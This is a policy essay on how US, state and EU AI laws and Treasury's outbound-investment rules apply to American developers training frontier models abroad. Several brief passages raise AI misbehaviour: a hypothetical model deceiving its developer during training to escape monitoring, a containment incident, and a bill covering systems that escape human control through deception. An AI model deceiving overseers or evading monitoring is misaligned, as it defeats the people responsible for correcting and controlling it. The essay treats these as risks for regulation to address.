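Deciding which companies to include is difficult. The California report warns that thresholds based on company size may catch large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting training compute instead of revenue or staff would avoid most of this problem, since a supermarket chain that fine-tunes a few models uses very little compute.

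A small new company might train only one model a year and stay below any limit meant for large developers, but that model could still be dangerous. The law should therefore keep a threshold for individual training runs alongside the one for developers. If the threshold for a run were 10^25 operations, a new company with only 20 employees would have to give notice when it rented chips in Norway to train its first large model.

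## 2023 to 2026: laws that put duties on training runs directly

No American law requires that notice today. The Commerce Department came closest in 2024, when it proposed that American developers report their largest training runs, including planned ones. California, New York and the European Union now have laws on the most capable models, and members of Congress have drafted others. Several of these laws cover an American developer that trains abroad, but they require much more of it when it releases a model than while it trains one.

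### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September.

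The proposal placed its duties on a "covered U.S. person", a term very close to Treasury's "US person". It required a covered person to notify Commerce if it conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A covered person also had to report acquiring or possessing a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

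The duty almost certainly covered training runs abroad, although Commerce never said so outright. It applied to "any AI model training run" by a covered person, and nothing in the text limited where the chips could be. Commerce used its definition of "United States" to identify people and companies, not to locate runs. It also counted companies' foreign branches as covered persons, which it had little reason to do if only domestic activity mattered.

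A company in San Francisco would have sent its report from there even if it trained the model abroad, which weakens the objection it could have raised that courts presume federal law stops at the border. American weapons makers could use a model trained in Norway as easily as one trained in Texas, which weakens the further objection that Commerce wanted the information in order to assess American industry.

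The proposal had two gaps that Treasury's rule does not. It gave parent companies no duty for their foreign subsidiaries, so a developer could have avoided reporting by having a Norwegian subsidiary conduct the run. It also covered individuals located in the United States but not foreign companies located there. An Emirati company could have operated a large cluster in New York without reporting it, even though its local employees were covered persons.

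### What developers would have told Commerce

Developers would have emailed a notification each quarter. Commerce would then have sent questions about the training and its security, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to expose a model's dangerous abilities or other flaws. The developer would have had 30 days to answer.

The proposal did not require any particular test, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen could honestly report having no results. It also did not give Commerce the power to delay or stop a run.

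Under the quarterly schedule, Commerce would also have learned of some runs only after they were over. A filing on 15 April would have had to list runs planned up to 15 October. But if a developer had decided on a run on 20 April and finished it in June, Commerce would first have learned of it on 15 July. By the estimates given earlier, the Abu Dhabi campus could pass 10^26 operations in 11 days, so this gap would matter more as clusters grew.

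The scheme would have required little work from companies. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance.

Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce reasoned that weapons makers would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The emergency powers act behind Treasury's rule requires a threat from abroad, and relying on the Defense Production Act avoids that problem. But a power to gather information would be a weak basis for requiring developers to get their safety cases approved.

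President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before Commerce had finalised the proposal. Trump's own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, created voluntary federal oversight of some frontier models. It gives the government limited access to them before release and explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). A developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi can therefore offer it to the government for testing, but does not have to.

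### California: no stated link to the state

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model on which they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

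The definition does not mention California. Read literally, it would include a lab in Paris with no Californian staff or customers, but a court would probably not apply the law to that lab. California's courts generally presume that state laws apply only within the state, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business elsewhere. The constitutional limits are fairly loose. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. But that law concerned meat sold in California, and a developer may train a model abroad without selling it in California.

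The uncertainty matters less for the companies most likely to train abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where their executives can write and publish the documents that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI trained a model above the threshold in Abu Dhabi, the law would very probably apply. The result is harder to predict for a company in Texas that trains in Norway and has not yet offered the model to Californians.

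The law could also be hard to enforce against foreign subsidiaries. A new Norwegian subsidiary with no revenue would still count as a large developer if its American parent earned enough. But the law has no equivalent of Treasury's rule on controlled foreign entities, so California might have to pursue a Norwegian company with no assets in the state. California could instead argue that the parent "initiated the training", which would be convincing if the parent's engineers started the run from San Francisco.

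### Which Californian duties apply during training

A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

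SB 53 requires the longest disclosures at release, when the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Some duties apply earlier. The developer must follow the security practices in its framework while the weights are still secret, and every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report certain dangers or violations.

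These duties could make a training run safer, but the developer decides most of what they require. If a developer commits in its framework to a pathogen test after each tenth of the planned computation, skipping one is a violation. But the state cannot demand an earlier test from a developer that committed only to one before release. The developer also does not have to tell anyone before it starts a run.

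Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a half-trained model in Abu Dhabi, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition until someone was hurt. The definition covers deceptive models better. If a model in training deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it unless the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it.

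The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which, like the fixed maximum in Treasury's rule, is too small to deter a large developer.

### New York: a link between the model and the state

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

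The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this narrower scope may help the law survive legal challenges.

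It also makes the law less useful during an offshore training run. Suppose a team in San Francisco trains a model on chips in Norway. The model has no connection with New York until someone uses it there, so the act may not apply until release. If engineers in the company's Manhattan office write part of the training code, the company is arguably developing the model partly in New York, so the act would apply at once. A developer could avoid this by keeping its New York staff off the project.

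Where the act applies, it goes further than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement to develop a frontier model even partly in New York.

The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company normally renews it every two years. It does not have to list training runs. But it must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the law, so New York could perhaps use the form to ask about planned runs and their locations. A developer might object in court that the legislature intended only a register of companies.

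### The European Union: a link to the market

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based or train their models. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every developer of such a model must generally document how it trained and tested the model. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. For a model trained in Abu Dhabi, that infrastructure could include the data centre.

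The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, they often know before training begins that they will meet the threshold. For a model bound for Europe, this notification is the closest existing equivalent to the early notice that a training-run duty would require.

It is less clear which other duties apply during training. Under the Commission's guidance, the risk duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. But the act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could dispute a penalty for something it did during training. A voluntary code of practice avoids part of this dispute, because the companies that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to run lighter evaluations at suitable points, which they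 may define by training compute.

The market link is strong for commercial models, because few large developers would give up European customers, but weak for a model that a company keeps for its own researchers and may never place on the market. A developer could also release a model in the United States first and decide later whether to offer it in Europe.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the European and American approaches, notes that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. For example, a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European compute threshold but below those of California and New York.

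### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It would cover developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

The heavier duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

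| Tier | Gross revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo an assessment by a federally licensed organisation of whether its precautions are adequate |

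The assessment of very large developers would go beyond California's SB 53, which mainly requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. Under the bill, an independent expert would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more lenient than the safety case discussed earlier, because a developer could defend a dangerous model by pointing to large enough benefits.

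Smaller companies could still train large models without these duties. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, a company could complete seven such runs in three years for $980 million and stay below the $1 billion limit, if it spent nothing else on AI development. A company that became large would have at least 90 days to publish its first framework, which is longer than many runs take.

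The words "foreign commerce" may not be enough to make the bill cover training abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court repeated its view that a general reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute apply overseas. The bill would probably still cover a San Francisco company that trained in Norway, because the company would publish its framework and hire its auditor in the United States. The argument for covering the company's Norwegian subsidiary would be weaker.

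The bill also may not cover a model still in training, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce. Unlike SB 53, it does not expressly include a developer that merely intends to exceed the compute threshold. A company training its first large model could argue that it had no duties until the run had passed 10^26 operations and someone had started using the model. Congress could solve both problems by covering planned models and stating that the location of the chips is irrelevant.

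The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws by treating any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty could be valuable during training if it applied to unreleased models.

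The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be stricter about release. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for information early. But the bill would only ban deployment outside the programme, so a company could finish a run abroad and use the model internally, provided it gave the department any information it requested.

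Another House bill would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). None of these bills has become law. In September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

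### Could federal law remove the state duties?

Congress can pre-empt state law by replacing it with a federal rule or by barring states from regulating a subject. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have pre-empted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the Act in a statement as "a single, clear national standard".

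President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects that some of these laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This objection could apply more easily to SB 53, which states no link to California, than to the RAISE Act. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

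An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and an agency can pre-empt one only if Congress has given it the authority. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal pre-emption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For now, SB 53 remains in force and New York's amendments are still scheduled to take effect.

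Pre-empting state law could make offshore training less regulated, even if Congress passed a safety law at the same time. California's duties begin when a developer starts a training run. If Congress replaced them with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, some developers might have no duties until later. Congress should therefore keep the state duties until a federal law clearly covers training, both at home and abroad.

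### What already covers an offshore run

The table compares the main measures. "Run abroad" means a run outside the United States by an American developer.

| Measure | Who owes the duty, and the main trigger | Does a run abroad count? | Owed before or during training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal | US persons; a run above 10^26 operations or a very large cluster | Almost certainly, unless a foreign subsidiary conducts it | Quarterly notice, including runs planned within six months; answers to questions | Never finalised |
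| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Very probably for developers based in California; less certain for others | Following the developer's own framework; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Only if the model is partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar to SB 53, plus a company disclosure statement | Amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
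| EU AI Act | Companies placing models on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 | Yes, if the model is for the EU market | Notice within two weeks of knowing the threshold will be met; possibly risk and security duties | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers in US commerce above 10^26; main duties depend on revenue and spending | Probably, if the developer is based in the US | A framework and annual audits, though the definitions may exclude a first run | Not passed |
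| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 for US commerce | Probably, if the developer plans to deploy in the US | Information for the testing programme | Not passed |

Suppose a Californian developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in Abu Dhabi on 1 February 2027. At the capacity Epoch AI projected for the campus, the run would take about 34 days and end on 7 March. The developer uses the model internally until June and then releases it.

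If the developer already plans to sell the model in Europe, it will probably have to notify the Commission before the run starts or soon afterwards. California will receive nothing at that point. The first document it receives about the model might be a summary of internal-use risk, sent after the run has ended and only if the developer has assessed that risk. New York might hold a disclosure statement that identifies the company but doesn't mention the run. The developer doesn't have to tell any federal agency about the run. Under the Commerce proposal, it would have given notice by 15 January if it had planned the run by then.

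An outbound-style rule could fill this gap by requiring every American developer to notify a federal agency before a large training run, wherever the chips are and whether or not the developer intends to sell the model. It could also make parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries, which none of the American measures clearly does. Congress could borrow California's definition of catastrophic risk and its requirement that developers follow a published framework, but it would still have to add tests at set points during training and a power to stop a dangerous run.

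The rule would make the most difference for a company in Texas that trains a model in Norway and keeps it for its own researchers. The European act would probably not apply because the company never sells the model. New York's act would not apply unless the company had some activity in the state, and California's might not apply either. A duty tied to the US person would cover the company from the day it planned the run.

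## 2025 to 2026: the rule in force, the COINS Act and the proposal to drop compute thresholds

Treasury has applied duties that attach to US persons for almost two years. In that time, investors have filed about 100 reports, Treasury has announced its first fine, and Congress has written the programme into law through the COINS Act. In October 2026, Treasury proposed replacing the 2024 rule with one that would drop the compute thresholds for AI. The 2024 rule stays in force until Treasury finalises the new regulations, which the Act requires it to do by 13 March 2027.

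### What 100 reports can and cannot reveal

The reports concerned chip and AI companies. According to the Treasury Department, they came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. Treasury received about 57 a year, less than a fifth of the maximum it had planned for.

A low count could mean that investors avoided deals, failed to report them or lost interest in China. American venture investment there had dropped steeply before 2025, so a further fall would not prove that the rule was working. A fairer test would compare Chinese AI start-ups that lost American backers with similar ones that never had any.

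The cost to investors is also mostly hidden. At Treasury's estimate of the labour involved, 57 reports cost less than $1 million a year. Investors probably spend far more researching deals that turn out to need no report. Demand for advice continued well after the rule took effect. In April 2026, two lawyers at Gibson Dunn wrote a guide to market practice for AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds (Wolber and Bhavsar, *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026).

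An agency that collected notices of training runs could check its count more easily. Few companies can train very large models, and most eventually release them or at least announce the clusters. If outside researchers listed 20 new American models above the threshold and the agency had received 12 notices, it would know roughly how many were missing and which companies to ask. The comparison would leave out models that companies kept for internal use.

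### The first fine

On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. Nobody reported the deal, and Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

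The investment itself was lawful. Treasury found it through routine monitoring of compliance and the market and did not explain how it set the fine, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI training by foreign subsidiaries. The investor was a fund in China, where Treasury has no inspectors and little chance of help from the courts. Treasury needed neither because the duty to report fell on an American parent, which it could fine at home. The same approach should work against an American developer whose Norwegian subsidiary starts a large training run without giving notice.

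Twice the value of the deal would have been only $184,956, so Treasury must have based the fine on the fixed maximum, which FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance* puts at roughly $370,000. Without that fixed amount, the smallest deals would carry the smallest penalties, however important they were. The same reasoning supports the minimum fine suggested earlier for training runs.

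The timing is less encouraging, because the penalty came about 14 months after the 19 May 2025 deadline for Amidi's report. That delay is tolerable for a missing form about a small shareholding, but in that time a developer could finish several training runs and use each model to help build the next. Treasury could also find the Noematrix deal because funding rounds leave traces in company registers and commercial databases. A training run leaves no such public record, so the agency would have to look for other evidence, such as cloud bills or a data centre's electricity use.

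Amidi's violation was fairly simple to prove. Treasury did not have to show that an American executive had directed a foreign firm's deal, or that a company had ignored signs of a very large model. Violations of those provisions are harder to prove, and a training law would rely on both.

### Manus and the question of where a company belongs

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks, such as compiling a market report, with little supervision. In spring 2025, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in the company. Treasury contacted Benchmark about the deal soon afterwards, according to Foreign Investment Watch (2025), which described Manus as headquartered in Beijing. Manus's earlier investors included the Chinese technology group Tencent.

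Manus then moved to Singapore. Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

Under the 2024 rule, a company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly managed in China, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of it. A start-up incorporated in the Cayman Islands and managed from Singapore could stop counting as Chinese once its founders had sold enough shares to non-Chinese investors, even if most of its engineers still worked in China.

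Moving after the deal should not have helped, because the rule applies to the facts at the time the investor completes the transaction. But Treasury would have had to establish where the managers of a small, mobile company were running it that month. It would also have been difficult to show that Manus was developing an AI system. The news site Semafor reported in May 2025 that Benchmark's lawyers had approved the investment partly because Manus built its product on other companies' models. As explained earlier, merely building software on an existing model does not count as developing an AI system under the 2024 rule.

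The case shows how easily a company can change some of the facts that determine its legal nationality. Manus may have had other reasons to leave, such as access to American AI models and foreign customers, but a rule that depends on where a company is headquartered gives companies another reason to move.

A training-run duty would face this problem in reverse, because it would apply to American developers instead of avoiding Chinese ones. A developer could reincorporate in Singapore while its researchers stayed in San Francisco. Treasury's definition of a US person would still cover the researchers individually, but the new parent company could argue that it was foreign. Coverage should therefore depend on where the developer does its main work as well as where it is registered.

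### What Congress wrote into law

Until December 2025, the programme rested on Biden's executive order and the emergency powers behind it. A later president could have revoked the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Congress removed much of that risk by passing the COINS Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 18 December. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes bipartisan agreement on putting the restrictions in statute and calls the Act's expansion of them modest.

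The act did not change the 2024 rule immediately, as HSF Kramer points out. It gave Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, so the deadline is March 2027. It also authorised $150 million a year for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, along with faster hiring (Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*, 2025). Congress still has to provide the money, but the sum is at least 75 times the staff cost that Treasury had expected in the programme's first year, so Congress evidently expected Treasury to do more than process filings.

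The act names five sectors:

- chips and microelectronics
- AI
- quantum technology
- high-performance computing
- hypersonic systems, such as missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound

The Treasury secretary can add others after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

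Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro joined China on the list of countries of concern. Critics note that sanctions already restrict business with the new countries, so adding them may achieve little (Military.com's *COINS Act*, 2026). Venezuela does not currently meet the definition in Treasury's proposal, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026).

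Two changes respond to complaints about the knowledge standard. The act lets investors ask Treasury for an advisory opinion on how it would treat a planned deal. It also lets Treasury create a public database of covered foreign persons, with a procedure for companies to request removal (Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*). The database would not be complete, so investors would still have to do their own research.

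Advisory opinions would be especially useful for training. A developer might not know whether ten connected reinforcement learning jobs count as one run or ten, and an answer would let it file correctly before starting. The agency would have to respond within days, since the developer's cluster might otherwise sit idle.

Congress added the COINS Act to the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Commerce had relied on when it proposed reports on large training runs. But the new provisions concern transactions with covered foreign persons, so they would not let Treasury regulate an American developer that trains its own model in Abu Dhabi. Congress would need to write a separate title for that, and the COINS Act shows that it is willing to write one for a programme that an agency has already tried.

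### AI becomes "super intelligence"

Treasury published its proposed regulations on 22 October 2026, and comments are due by 7 December. The proposal replaces the 2024 rule's term "AI systems" with "super intelligence systems", or SI systems, because an executive order of 29 September renamed AI as super intelligence, as Stan explains.

The new name is misleading for readers outside government. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal counts anything that runs on an AI model as an SI system, including agent software, industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars.

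The proposal would ban covered investments in firms that develop any such system. The next table lists this and the other main changes, drawing on Rhodium Group, WilmerHale and an alert from the law firm Wiley, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rules Add Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban, report or neither, depending on use and training compute | Ban for developers of any SI system |
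| Biotechnology | Not a separate sector | Bans covering much of drug development, gene sequencing technology, laboratory automation and brain-computer interfaces |
| Chips and data-centre hardware | Bans for the more advanced activities, reports for some others | More bans, including high-bandwidth memory and optical components for AI data centres; reports for making or designing any other chip |
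| Countries of concern | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| American executives at foreign firms | Must not knowingly direct banned deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct |
| Who counts as Chinese | Incorporation, headquarters, place of management or half ownership | Also the location of main business activities, and control by contract or other means |
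| Government lists | A listing can turn a reportable deal into a banned one | The same, with more lists, including the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies |

The proposal also includes an exception for deals of up to $50,000. Wiseman and Tang describe the proposed rule as applying only above that amount, but Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says the exception removes only the duty to report. If that is correct, the exception would not affect AI deals, because none of them would be merely reportable.

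In 2025, Amidi broke the law only by failing to report its fund's investment in Noematrix. Under the proposal, an American would probably be banned from making that investment, so Amidi would have to take all reasonable steps to prevent its fund from making it, rather than just report it.

American companies with operations in China would also have to reconsider their plans. Under the 2024 rule, a carmaker could form some joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop self-driving software, as long as it reported them. The proposal would generally prohibit these ventures.

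### Executives who must report their own employers

The proposed duty on executives is the change most relevant to a law on AI training abroad. Suppose an American partner at a fund in London approves an investment in a Chinese company that makes ordinary chips. The fund is not a US person and no American controls it, so under the 2024 rule nobody has to tell Treasury. Under the proposal, the partner would have to report the deal personally.

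A duty on an American chief scientist in Paris to report an unsafe training run would work in much the same way. The proposal would therefore be a useful precedent for requiring an individual to tell the US government what a foreign employer is doing, but it would not solve the conflict with confidentiality agreements and foreign secrecy laws.

Rhodium Group expects the change to complicate recusal and worries that foreign firms will see Americans as liabilities. Foreign labs could react the same way to a training law, although a leading AI scientist is harder to replace than one of several people who can approve an investment.

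### A wider test of control

The proposal would treat a company as Chinese if a Chinese person has power over its managers through voting shares, a contract "or otherwise". A Chinese founder with 20% of the shares and a contractual right to appoint the managers could bring a Singaporean company within the rule. Where a company mainly does business would also count, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably added that test to avoid another case like Manus, and says the test would also cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

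These tests are harder for an investor to apply than checking a shareholder register. A founder's influence may depend on a private agreement the investor has never seen, and a company's main activities may move as it grows. Treasury would save research by dropping compute thresholds, but new research into contracts and office locations could offset part of that saving.

A developer could apply both tests more easily because it knows its own contracts and where its staff work. A training law that used the same idea to identify the foreign companies an American developer controls could cover an Abu Dhabi venture in which the developer holds exactly half the votes but manages the cluster under a service agreement. The 2024 test for controlled foreign entities would not normally cover that venture.

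The wording would need limits, because "or otherwise" could include a cloud provider that can switch off a customer's chips for not paying but has no say in how the customer trains its model. The test suggested earlier, based on who decides whether to start, change or stop the run, would leave the provider with its own narrower duties.

### Why drop the compute thresholds?

According to Rhodium Group, AI develops too quickly for one benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest, so Treasury stopped trying to distinguish them and banned investment in all models.

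The history of the thresholds supports this explanation. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best-known Chinese models, was trained with about a third of the computation that would have triggered the ban. An American could therefore have bought a share of its developer after filing a report, even though Treasury was trying to keep Americans from investing in advanced Chinese AI. A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but Treasury would have had to keep lowering it as training required less computation.

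A flat ban would also be easier to administer. Treasury would no longer have to argue with investors about how many operations were used by a company in Hangzhou, which holds most of the evidence. It would only have to show that the company developed something that ran on a model.

Neither reason applies fully to a duty on American developers. The agency could require the developer to state its training compute and could check the answer against its chip records. A compute threshold can still be a workable way to decide which American developers must file a notice, even if it is a poor way to judge a Chinese company from Washington.

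The complaint about speed does apply to safety duties on AI training. Treasury proposed to abandon the 2024 thresholds less than 22 months after they took effect. That supports letting an agency update any threshold for training runs after public comment, much as the COINS Act lets Treasury add technologies.

Dropping the thresholds would also mean that Treasury receives fewer reports about American money in Chinese AI because, as Stan notes, investors would lose the option of simply reporting an AI deal. Early information is one of the main benefits of regulating training runs, and an outright ban would provide less of it than a reporting requirement.

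### Early reactions

Lawyers disagree about how large the proposed changes are. WilmerHale calls them a significant expansion. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rules Add Biotech and AI Prohibitions* describes modest changes to the technologies and countries covered, though it counts the AI and biotechnology restrictions among the most important. WilmerHale's description is more accurate for AI investors, because deals they could previously make and report would become illegal.

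Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the proposal and told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expected investors to need "more substantial compliance programs". Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal a first step in a long process that would presumably lead to stronger enforcement.

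Rhodium Group is more concerned about companies from other countries. It says Treasury worries that the rule would keep American drug companies away from Chinese research that European competitors could still buy. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners for similar controls, and notes that Beijing is developing its own outbound restrictions.

American AI developers would probably make the same complaint about a training-run duty that applied to them in Norway but not to their European and Chinese competitors. A duty to give notice would disadvantage them little, but a safety case that delayed a run by two months could disadvantage them a good deal. That delay would give the United States a similar reason to seek agreements with the countries that host large data centres.

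Treasury may still change the proposal in response to comments, but it will have about three months between the end of the comment period and the statutory deadline, which is not much time to redesign the AI provisions. The new rules would not apply retroactively, and Treasury could continue to penalise earlier conduct under the 2024 rule, such as an investor's failure to report a deal in 2025.

### Why a safety duty still needs a dividing line

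A flat rule can work when the government wants to keep Americans from investing. Investors comply by not making the deal, and a wider ban does not require Treasury to inspect more AI systems. If the ban includes a harmless maker of parcel-sorting robots, the main harm is a lost investment. Treasury has decided that this harm is acceptable in a few countries it regards as adversaries.

If Congress borrowed the proposal's definition of an SI system and required a safety case for each one, the duty would bind almost every American software company, since most now use an AI model in their products. A hospital that added a chatbot to its booking page could have to produce the same documents as OpenAI. Restricting the duty to companies that train models would reduce the number covered, but many firms that fine-tune small models would still be included.

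Safety cases would also create work for the government. If reviewing one cost an agency $1 million, the entire $150 million that Congress authorised each year for the outbound programme would pay for 150 reviews. By the earlier estimate, one large cluster could complete more than 150 runs of 10^23 operations in a week. Reviewers who had to read a safety case for every run would have no time left for the few runs that might produce a dangerous model.

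By contrast, the forecast cited earlier was that a total of 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. At the same assumed cost, an agency could review that many over several years, although it would also have to handle large updates and unreleased models. The threshold may be imperfect, but it reduces the work to an amount an agency could handle.

The flat approach does suit one narrow kind of training rule, a ban on American developers training any model of their own at a data centre in a country of concern, because the aim would again be to keep Americans out. For sites in Norway or the UAE, where the aim is to have the developer train carefully, the law needs to define which runs are large or dangerous enough to justify the effort.

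## December 2026: a training-run duty assembled from the rule and tested on cases

A limited search of think-tank papers, law reviews and draft AI treaties found no proposal to use the outbound rule as a model for AI safety law, and none to impose safety duties on developers because of their nationality. No legislature or agency appears to have considered the duty assembled below.

### Proposals that come close

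The nearest match is the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a House bill that would have let the president control activities related to certain dangerous AI systems by US persons, "wherever located". They could have needed a Commerce Department licence for any activity that might support the design, development or production of such a system. The bill had no compute threshold. It covered systems that had, or were likely to acquire, dangerous abilities such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control through deception. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), but it never became law, and the document archive AGORA lists it as defunct.

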